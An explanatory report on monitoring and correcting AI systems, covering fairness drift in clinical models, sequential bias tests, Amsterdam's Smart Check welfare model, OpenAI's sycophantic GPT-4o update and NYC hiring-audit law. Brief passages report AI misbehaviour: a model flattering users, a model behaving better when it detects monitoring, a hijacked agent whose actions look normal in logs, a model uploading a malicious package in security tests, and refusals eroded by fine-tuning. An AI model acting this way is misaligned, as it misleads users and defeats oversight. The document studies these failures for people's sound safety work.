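*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the changes in the first three rows of this table. The last row is fairness drift, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance that drifts differently for different groups.

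| What changes | Example | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A hospital starts treating more elderly patients | Recent inputs with the training data |
| Outcomes | More patients have flu in winter | How often the outcome occurs |
| The link between inputs and outcomes | A new treatment saves patients who would once have died | Predictions with what happened |
| The gap between groups | Predictions get worse for women but not for men | Errors in each group |

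Large changes are easy to notice. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a model that warned of sepsis produced 43% more alerts, and its users temporarily switched it off (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025, *Emerging algorithmic bias*).

Fairness drift is easier to miss because overall accuracy can stay the same. Suppose a model classifies 90% of people correctly in both group A, which has 900 people, and group B, which has 100. A year later, it classifies 91% of group A and 81% of group B correctly. Overall accuracy is still 90%, but errors in group B have nearly doubled. *FMMO* (2026) reports a similar effect from an experiment that altered the age and race data a model received. Accuracy barely changed, but the false positive rate rose by 32.55% for the protected group and by 26% for the other.

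### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis and colleagues studied fairness drift in records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. Using data from 2013, they trained three models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then tested the models on each quarter's results from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black patients with white patients and women with men. The models did not use race as an input, and clinicians never used them to guide care.

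Some gaps grew, some shrank and some barely changed. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and white patients, but more so for Black patients. It had been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients in 2013, so this small advantage presumably became a disadvantage. The readmission model also became less accurate, but the gap between Black and white patients stayed about the same.

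In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between women and men widened while the calibration gap narrowed. (In a well-calibrated model, about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk develop the condition.) But the calibration gap narrowed because the predicted risks became less reliable for men and stayed about the same for women, so the change benefited neither group.

Monitoring only accuracy can also mislead a hospital about which group a model serves worse. In 2013 the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, because it raised fewer false alarms about them, but the share of pneumonia cases it caught was 18 points lower for women.

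Davis and colleagues also ran an automatic monitor that compared predicted risks with actual results and triggered an update when the match got worse. Over the ten years, it triggered two updates to the model for deaths, six to the one for readmissions and four to the one for pneumonia. But the monitor pooled all patients, so a growing gap between groups could not trigger an update unless it also affected the overall figures. The study is exploratory and didn't correct for its many statistical tests. Still, it is good evidence that a fairness check at launch can't be relied on for the next ten years.

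### How many people does an alarm need?

Suppose a system selects 50% of 1,000 people in one group and 38% of 50 people in another. The impact ratio is 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. But the z-score, which compares the gap with what chance would produce, is only about 1.7, below the usual cutoff of 1.96, so an alarm would be premature. If the smaller group had 100 people and the rates stayed the same, the z-score would be about 2.3, which is high enough to justify an alarm.

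The smaller group must include about 72 people for this gap to be statistically significant. Even then, if the true long-run rates are 50% and 38%, the observed gap will by chance be too small to reach significance about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the employer needs about 155 people in the smaller group. If ten people from that group apply each month, reaching that number will take more than a year.

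Measuring error rates requires even larger groups, because the rate of missed deaths can be calculated only from patients who died. In the veterans' records, Native American and Alaska Native patients had 11,396 operations over the ten years, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of about 1%, that is roughly three deaths a quarter, far too few to show how well a model predicts deaths in this group. Davis and colleagues had to limit their racial comparison to Black and white patients.

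*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes the same problem with a Stanford model for advance care planning, in which patients discuss the care they would want in future. The researchers tested the model on 225 patients and found that its positive predictions were right only 29% of the time for one group of Hispanic or Latino patients, compared with 80% overall. But for many other groups, they could draw no conclusion because they had fewer than ten patients to calculate a measure from.

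### Checking again and again

A test with a one-in-twenty false alarm rate is reasonable if an employer runs it once. If the employer tests a fair system every month on new applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% in a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 71% in two years. Comparing several groups on several measures produces false alarms even faster, and people who get too many stop responding.

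One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tried halving the permitted false alarm rate with every batch of data. If the rate starts at 5%, it falls to 2.5% for the first batch, 1.25% for the second, and less than 0.1% for the sixth. By then, only a very large gap will trigger an alarm.

They recommend a sequential test, which keeps its false alarm rate however often someone looks at the results. Imagine a sceptic who starts with $1 and bets that the system favours group A. Each round compares one person from each group. If the sceptic stakes 24% of the money, it grows by 24% when the system selects only the person from A, shrinks by 24% when it selects only the person from B, and otherwise stays the same. In general, the sceptic's wealth after round t is

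$$W_t=W_{t-1}\left[1+\lambda_t(a_t-b_t)\right]$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the share staked, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are 1 if the system selects the person and 0 if it rejects them. If the system is fair, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance of reaching $20 is at most one in twenty, however long the betting goes on. The monitor therefore raises its alarm at $20. With selection rates of 50% and 38%, the money typically grows by about 1.5% a round and reaches $20 after roughly 200 rounds.

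In practice, the size and direction of the gap aren't known in advance, so the monitor adjusts the stake as results come in, and detection takes somewhat longer. A gap half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The employer can also subtract a tolerated gap, such as 5 points, from each comparison so that trivial differences seldom cause an alarm.

In tests on credit, census and insurance data, the betting method usually detected unfairness sooner than batch tests with increasingly strict limits. Uncorrected repeated tests were occasionally faster, but only with false alarm rates above 50%. The betting method also detected the change when Chugg and colleagues replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. But it may never raise an alarm if a gap soon closes.

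An older sequential method, the cumulative sum, adds up how far each month's gap exceeds a limit. Months below the limit reduce the total, but never below zero. With a limit of 10 points and an alarm at a total of 10, a steady gap of 13 points adds 3 a month and triggers an alarm in the fourth month. A gap of 25 points triggers one immediately. Lowering the alarm level speeds up detection but produces more false alarms. *KAISEN* (2026) applies the method to gaps between groups of patients and notes that little such work exists for clinical AI.

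*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested a cumulative-sum monitor on 21 combinations of model and dataset. Nine set off the alarm almost immediately because their fairness gaps were too large from the start. Under simulated drift, five more set it off after seven or eight steps, and the other seven never did. In one of those seven, the gap rose from 0.010 to about 0.13 but did not stay above the limit of 0.1 long enough to set off the alarm.

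Even a real change in the gap may not come from the model. Suppose a model errs on 20% of complicated operations and 5% of simple ones, and these rates are the same for both groups of patients. If 20% of group A's operations and 40% of group B's are complicated, the error rates are 8% and 11%. If group B's share then rises to 60%, its error rate rises to 14% and the gap doubles. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend methods such as reweighting the data to account for such differences. In this example, the gap would disappear if both groups had the same mix of operations. But group B's patients do suffer more errors, so the hospital would still have a reason to improve the model for complicated operations.

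### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A monitor that tracks 30-day deaths is at least a month behind, and an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. An effective system can also look less accurate than it is, because if a warning leads doctors to save a patient, the log shows a warning and a survivor, which looks like a false alarm.

A monitor can avoid the wait by checking only the model's inputs and outputs. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a monitor using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Each day, the monitor tested whether the model's outputs for the previous 14 days differed from those for earlier patients.

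The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two kinds of blood test. After one of these changes, the model became much worse at predicting deaths among patients with diseases of the nervous system. The monitor also detected a change in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic. A comparison of the whole pandemic period with earlier years found no significant change, which can happen when a short disruption is averaged over a long period.

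This kind of monitor can miss a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If a new treatment halves deaths among patients with the same test results, the model still gives them the same scores, which are now all too high. *FMMO* concludes that these monitors can't reliably detect harm to one group unless someone also measures performance by group.

Stanford HAI describes a method that estimates how uncertain a model is about each brain scan it checks for bleeding. This gives the clinician a warning when the scan is checked, but it doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes for one group of patients than another.

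### When nobody recorded the group

Many job applicants, including many in the pymetrics records, don't state their race, and those who do may not be typical. When such information is missing, some organisations estimate race from surname and neighbourhood, or sex from first name. Random errors in these estimates make differences between groups look smaller.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size and have selection rates of 50% and 38%, and the estimate of group membership is right for 80% of each group. The people labelled A are 80% A and 20% B, so their selection rate is 47.6%. The rate for those labelled B is 40.4%. The impact ratio rises from 0.76 to 0.85, so a system that should fail the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

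Analysts can correct for this if they know the error rate and the errors are random. Errors that depend on where people live are harder to correct. For example, the method might label Black applicants from mostly white suburbs as white. If employers select these applicants more often than other Black applicants, the selection rate for those still labelled Black will be too low, which can make the gap look larger than it is.

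Developers of public chatbots may know even less about their users. Participants in the NIST workshops wanted to know whether users were children or doctors, for example, because this changes what is at stake. But collecting this information can invade users' privacy.

### Monitoring written answers

Summaries and medical notes have no selection rate, so someone has to score them before comparing groups. A hospital could have clinicians score a sample of AI-written notes for omissions and invented facts, then compare the scores across patient groups.

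*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system that combines such scoring with feedback from clinicians and technical checks. It also cites an earlier trial of AI scribes, which write up conversations between doctors and patients. The trial covered 8,527 visits and measured time and burnout, but not the accuracy of the notes. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes how the university's health system developed measures for its own AI scribes. The priorities included safety, equity and effects on work.

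User feedback is a poor substitute for a random sample. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Having another AI model score the text is cheaper, but that model may have biases of its own, such as the preference for its own writing that Xu and colleagues found.

### How many hospitals check?

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI built into their patient record systems. Among the hospitals using predictive AI:

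| | Most or all models | Some or a few | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The share that checked most or all of their models for bias had risen from 44% in 2023. About 5% said they checked none, but the "don't know" answers are worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports slightly lower figures from the same survey, 52.9% for bias and 53.3% for monitoring. About a third of the hospitals using predictive AI did not check most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch.

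These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their AI systems. Only about half of those invited replied, and they were reporting on themselves. A hospital that compared a system's results for men and women only once could give the same answer about bias as one that tests several groups every quarter. The survey also didn't cover what the checks found.

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. That figure covers only the tools' own plans, so it doesn't contradict the survey, but it suggests that much of the monitoring is left to hospitals. According to IHI, most hospitals lack the staff and money to monitor the tools comprehensively.

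### Security after release

Security monitoring draws on logs, alerts about known flaws, and reports from other organisations. A use log records what the model read, which tools it used and on whose behalf it acted. The log can reveal an attack in progress, such as when an email assistant suddenly forwards hundreds of files, but only if somebody is watching closely. Nobody was watching closely during Anthropic's security tests.

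Logs can be incomplete. Rao and colleagues report that logs may be scattered across many computers and that employees may use AI through personal accounts their employer can't see. A hijacked agent's actions can look normal in a log, and a model might behave better when it detects monitoring.

Dependency alert tools compare the packages a program uses with public lists of known flaws and notify the programmer of any match. They won't find an unsafe database query in the company's own code, because no public list describes that code. They also can't flag a flaw until someone has discovered and reported it. If a flawed package enters a product in January, a researcher reports the flaw in September, and the company installs a fix in November, the product is vulnerable for ten months, but a count that starts with the alert shows only two. Even a fast alert may come too late, since the malicious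 package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded reached real systems within about an hour.

Incident reports let organisations learn from attacks on others. But Rao and colleagues found that companies have little incentive to report incidents, that public databases use different criteria, and that which incidents become known depends heavily on news coverage. A rise in reports may therefore reflect more publicity rather than more attacks.

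None of these sources can reveal a weakness that nobody has yet found or exploited. A biased system produces evidence with every decision, but a security flaw may produce none until someone attacks. A log without break-ins is therefore evidence of safety only if attackers have tried. If 600 independent prompt injections reached a model and all failed, its operator could be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 0.5% of the time, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Those failures would reveal little about methods that nobody had tried. To test those, the operator has to attack its own system or pay someone else to do it.

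## Does retraining remove a fault or create a new one?

Retraining often does both. It can remove much of the fault it targets but add a different one, and a developer who tests only for the original fault will miss the new one. Amsterdam corrected a welfare model that wrongly flagged too many foreign applicants, and the corrected model wrongly flagged too many Dutch ones. Fine-tuning made several AI models write safer code, but more of the code didn't work.

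### Ways to correct a system

| Correction | What it changes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the system | Who or what makes the decision | The replacement has faults of its own |
| Change the threshold | The score at which the system acts | The scores rank people in the wrong order |
| Correct or reweight the data | What the next model learns | New cases differ from the old records |
| Add a fairness constraint | What training rewards | The constraint omits a group or measure that matters |
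| Fine-tune the model | How the finished model behaves | The new training disturbs something the model did well |

Changing the threshold is the easiest repair because it leaves the model unchanged. But no single threshold could have fixed the US health-care algorithm that ranked patients by cost, because the algorithm gave Black patients the same scores as healthier white patients.

A fairness constraint changes the training itself. Ordinary training minimises errors, and the constraint adds a penalty for the gap between groups:

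$$\text{total penalty}=\text{errors}+\lambda\times\text{gap}$$

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap between groups. Suppose a model misses 10% of sick patients in group A and 20% in group B. Training can close the gap by finding more of group B's sick patients or by missing more of group A's. A model that misses 20% in both groups satisfies the constraint, but it is worse for group A and no better for group B.

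### Reweighting two groups

Reweighting makes some training examples count more than others. Suppose a city has 800 files from past investigations. Investigators found a problem in 40% of group A's files and 80% of group B's, and the city suspects they judged group B too harshly.

| | A, problem | A, no problem | B, problem | B, no problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual files | 240 | 360 | 160 | 40 |
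| Files if both groups had the overall rate of 50% | 300 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each file | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 2.5 |

Each weight is the second row divided by the first. In general, for group g and outcome y,

$$w=\frac{n_g\,n_y}{n\,n_{gy}}$$

where $n$ is the number of files, $n_g$ the number in the group, $n_y$ the number with the outcome, and $n_{gy}$ the number with both. For group B's files without a problem, this is 200 × 400 / (800 × 40) = 2.5. A mistake on one of those files now costs the model 2.5 times as much during training. With the weights applied, half of each group's files show a problem, so knowing someone's group no longer helps the model predict the outcome.

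If group B really did have more problems, the model learns something false from the weights. The weights also make 40 files count as much as 100, so a few wrong labels among them can do a lot of damage. And they balance only the groups in the table, so women in group B could still fare worse than men in group B.

### Adding examples for English learners

Weighting helps little when a group has almost no examples to weight. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *BRIDGE the Gap*, with software that marks short written answers in California's eighth-grade science test. Human raters scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of theirs scored 2. A model trained on such data has very few excellent answers in a learner's English to learn from, so it may treat fluent phrasing as a sign of scientific knowledge.

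The researchers trained a model on a small sample of answers to each of five questions, then added 20 top-scoring answers from English learners. They got these by copying existing answers, having GPT-4o paraphrase them, or taking more real ones from data they had set aside. In their own method, called BRIDGE, GPT-4o rewrote the scientific content of another student's top answer in the language patterns of an English learner. A second model then discarded rewrites that looked artificial.

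The table shows bias amplification in percentage points. The baseline is the gap in top marks from human raters between English learners and other students.

| Question | Nothing added | Copies | Paraphrases | BRIDGE | More real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.82 | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.32 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
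| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 1.31 |

BRIDGE reduced amplification on four of the five questions and changed accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. On question 4, every correction, including the real answers, made the average worse. Results varied a lot from one training run to the next. The improvement was statistically significant on questions 1 and 5 but inconclusive on question 3.

BRIDGE fixes only the gap the model added, which was 3% to 9% of the gap already in the human marks. It also depends on separating what a student knows from how the student writes, but essay markers assess the writing too. The rewritten answers got the top mark automatically, so if GPT-4o dropped a key fact from one, the model learned to reward an incomplete answer.

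### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city later gave several versions of the model to journalists from Trouw, MIT Technology Review and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. It also ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing.

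The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

The city had to decide what "fair" meant. It chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation is a burden on the person investigated. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first model:

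| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

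In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that it was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

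The city then reweighted its training data by nationality, in the same directions as in the table of 800 files. Western applicants with a problem counted for more, and non-Western applicants with a problem counted for less. On the test data, the two groups now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

But the correction covered only nationality, and Lighthouse Reports found that it had widened two other gaps. Full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, were now at a greater disadvantage, and the city hadn't checked the results for them. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew substantially. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that balancing nationality overall could still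 leave migrant women worse off. In March 2022, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates had asked the city to drop the project.

In a live pilot in 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June–August, while the official entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, gives April–July.) Bias returned in the other direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also sent more people to investigators, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right ones.

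There were too many investigations because more than half of the files in the training data showed a problem, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work. If 7% is roughly the true rate and the scores were accurate for the training data, an application with a score of 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of needing investigation. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to select only applications with at least a 56% chance.

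A higher threshold might not have fixed the reversed bias, because its cause is still unclear. The weights balanced the old records, but the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those in the records. Some of the gap between women and men could also be due to chance. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, z would be only 1.4, below the usual cutoff of 1.96 for statistical significance. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, z would be 2.1.

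The project team wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping was the cautious choice, but it didn't clearly make the process fairer. The city returned to caseworkers whose errors fell mostly on women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that the model had wrongly flagged in the pilot. The city can't easily tell whether the model or the caseworkers did worse. Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with, although the Pulitzer Center says that a person reviewed the same applications. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its caseworkers. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check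 as out of use but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process does.

### When fixing one bias worsens another

Language models show a side effect similar to the one that hurt parents in Amsterdam. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four corrections to ten fairly small models. Each correction targeted one kind of stereotype (about race, religion, gender or profession), and the researchers then measured all four kinds. The test gives a model a sentence about a person and compares the probabilities the model assigns to a stereotyped continuation and to one that contradicts the stereotype. A model with no preference rates the stereotyped continuation as more probable 50% of the time.

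Two of the corrections subtracted the direction in which the model's internal calculations differ between phrases such as "he is" and "she is", either at one layer of the model or at the last five. The third edited a few of the model's stored numbers, and the fourth added an instruction to the prompt. These corrections sometimes reduced the bias they targeted, but they frequently increased another bias or made the model less coherent. Chand and colleagues expected this because a model represents different social ideas in overlapping ways, so changing one also changes the others.

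The results for religion are the least certain because they rest on 78 examples, and a model with no preference could score anywhere from about 39% to 61% by chance. A model's preference for one sentence over another also doesn't show that it would reject a job applicant. Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one, which Gao and colleagues suspect happened when newer models began to favour Black names in hiring tests.

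### How an update added a fault to ChatGPT

Developers also retrain models that have no urgent fault, to improve them. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's account is included here because it is unusually detailed about how a fault can get past a developer's tests, although sycophancy is neither a gap between groups nor a security weakness.

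OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model learns from several reward signals that score its answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without anyone wanting it. In a made-up example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering answer scores 6 on the main signal and 9 from users.

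| Weight on main signal and user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 7.6 | 6.3 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

Neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer, but training now favours flattery.

The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, and a small number of trial users seemed to like it. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of user approval that had helped cause the fault. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

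Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to this vague unease, which it now calls the wrong decision. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behavioural problems block a release even when the figures look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to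 announce even small updates. OpenAI's account doesn't show how well these commitments have worked.

### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

Fine-tuning adjusts the same numbers that store everything else a model has learned. If the new examples never require an old skill, nothing in the training preserves it, and the skill can fade. Computer scientists call this catastrophic forgetting. This forgetting can be useful, as when further training on clean text gradually weakened the behaviour that Souly and colleagues had planted in a model.

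Refusing dangerous requests is also learned behaviour, so it can fade in the same way. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on harmless questions about its products might make it more likely to help with an attack. Testing how well the chatbot answers product questions wouldn't reveal this. How much the refusals weaken depends on the model, the examples and the length of training, so the company has to test them again.

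### Fine-tuning for safer code

Fine-tuning can also target security directly. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues had five models complete ten pieces of code in each of four programming languages. Each piece was prone to a well-known weakness, such as SQL injection. Before any correction, between 40% and 90% of the programs contained at least one weakness, depending on the model and the language.

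The researchers fine-tuned four of the models on 54 secure examples per language. They also tried three kinds of prompt, and the best one had the model write its own instructions for secure coding and then follow them. The table averages their results for those four models.

| Language | Drop in insecure programs, fine-tuning | Drop, best prompt | Functional tests passed before | After fine-tuning | After best prompt |
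|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 80% | 73% | 92% | 90% | 89% |
| Go | 87% | 64% | 86% | 71% | 69% |
| JavaScript | 51% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 83% |
| Java | 41% | 20% | 90% | 94% | 91% |

Fine-tuning was the better correction in every language, and it eliminated SQL injection. But Go had both the largest gain in security and the largest loss of functionality. Part of that gain may therefore come from code that doesn't work, since a program that fails to open a file can't open the wrong one. Java lost no functionality, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Another AI model wrote the functional tests, so small differences in their results are unreliable.

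Some repairs also added new kinds of weakness, in about 11% of cases with fine-tuning and about 20% with the best prompt. Some models checked a visitor's input with the kind of slow text pattern described earlier, and others added logs that recorded unfiltered text. The worst prompt contained the model's own insecure code and an instruction not to write anything similar. In JavaScript, this prompt slightly increased the average number of insecure programs.

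The figures for fine-tuning are probably too favourable, because the training examples were secure solutions to the ten exercises in the main test. Results were mixed on three new exercises involving the same types of weakness. GPT-4.1 improved more on the new Python exercises than on the originals (83% against 74%, weighted by severity), but DeepSeek's model improved less on the new Java ones (61% against 79%). Fine-tuning seems to teach more than the answers to particular exercises, but the study doesn't show that it helps with weaknesses missing from the training examples.

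### Fairness, privacy and robustness

A fairness correction can increase the privacy risk for members of a small group. In the reweighting example, 40 files each count 2.5 times. The extra weight pushes training towards fitting those files exactly, and if the model memorises them, its predictions for those people will have unusually high confidence. Someone who can query the model may then be able to work out that a particular person was in the city's investigation files.

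Protecting privacy can make a model less accurate for small groups. A common method adds random noise to hide any one person's contribution, and the noise has to be about as large for a small group as for a big one. If the noise typically shifts a count by five people, it changes a rate by half a percentage point in a group of 1,000 and by 10 points in a group of 50.

Training a model for robustness, so that small changes to an input don't change its answer, can also make it less accurate for some groups. Suppose a blood marker is 5 in healthy patients, 10 in group A's sick patients and 6 in the few sick patients in group B. A cut-off of 5.5 classifies everyone correctly. The developer then trains the model to withstand errors of up to 1 in any reading. With the old cut-off, such an error could make a healthy patient look sick or a sick patient in group B look healthy. A cut-off of 7 prevents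 these mistakes for all the healthy patients and group A, so training moves the cut-off there. But the new cut-off misses every sick patient in group B, even when the readings are correct.

These examples show why the conflicts can arise but don't measure how often they do. More data about the small group would ease all the conflicts, and so would a second blood test that separates group B's sick patients from its healthy ones. A developer who makes a model fairer, more private or more robust should measure the other two properties again, separately for each group.

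### Retesting and keeping the old version

After any change, a developer should repeat every test the system has had to pass, not just the one for the fault being fixed. For a hiring model, that means checking selection rates for every group in every position, including groups nobody has complained about. For a coding model, it means running functional tests as well as attacks. The developer also has to test the complete update, because changes that look harmless separately may cause problems together, as OpenAI suspects they did in GPT-4o.

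Testing a retrained system on old data isn't enough, as Amsterdam found. It is safer to also run the new version alongside the old one on live cases for a while, without acting on the new version's answers. This shows how the two versions differ on the same people, but not how users respond to the new one. The developer can then use the new version for a small share of cases and compare again.

OpenAI could undo its update within about a day because it still had the earlier model. An organisation that wants the same option has to keep the old model with its prompts, settings and thresholds, and check periodically that they still work together. Restoring the old version also brings back any faults the update had fixed. If one of those is a security flaw, the organisation needs some other protection in the meantime, such as removing the model's permission to send email.

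Restoring the old version affects only later decisions. Someone still has to find the people the faulty version rejected or flagged and decide their cases again. This is possible only if the log records which version handled each case.

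## Can an audit be trusted?

An audit can be trusted about what it tested if the auditor had enough access to the system and would have published a bad result. Many of the bias audits that New York City requires of employers don't meet these conditions. They leave out applicants whose race or sex wasn't recorded, they often mix several companies' data, and the employer or its vendor picks the auditor. Even so, audits have exposed faults that outsiders could not otherwise have seen.

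### What an auditor does

The auditor and the client first agree on the scope, meaning which system, version and decisions the audit covers. They also agree on criteria, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every group in every position. The auditor then gets access to the system or its records, runs the tests and reports the results.

An audit's result can depend on the scope chosen for it. The pymetrics models passed when the company's researchers pooled all positions, but 82 positions failed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. Amsterdam missed the harm its reweighted welfare model did to full-time parents, and journalists found that harm by testing more groups.

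Access matters just as much.

| What the auditor can see | Faults this can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Different answers to paired applications; attacks that work | Gaps among real applicants; a backdoor with an unknown trigger |
| Records of decisions and training data | Low selection rates in particular positions; a badly chosen target | Responses to inputs that nobody has sent yet |
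| The model's internals and the code around it | Reliance on a proxy; unsafe database queries; excessive permissions | Harm that depends on how people use the output |

Researchers needed only outputs to discover that language models treat Black and white names differently. But the fault in the US health-care algorithm appeared only when researchers compared its outputs with records of how ill the patients were.

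Access to a system's internals lets an auditor test its parts separately, which makes it easier to find the cause of a fault. Developers resist giving this access because their model could be copied and stolen. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which the auditor can run any test through an interface but never sees the model's parameters. Amsterdam did something similar with its data when it ran the journalists' tests on records that it could not legally share. Under such arrangements, the auditor has to trust that the organisation ran the tests on the right model and data.

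### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of whether compulsory audits work. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023.

DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains the main duties. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per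 day.

The law only requires companies to measure and publish the ratio. It sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. When the law took effect, some news outlets wrongly reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software wasn't racist or sexist.

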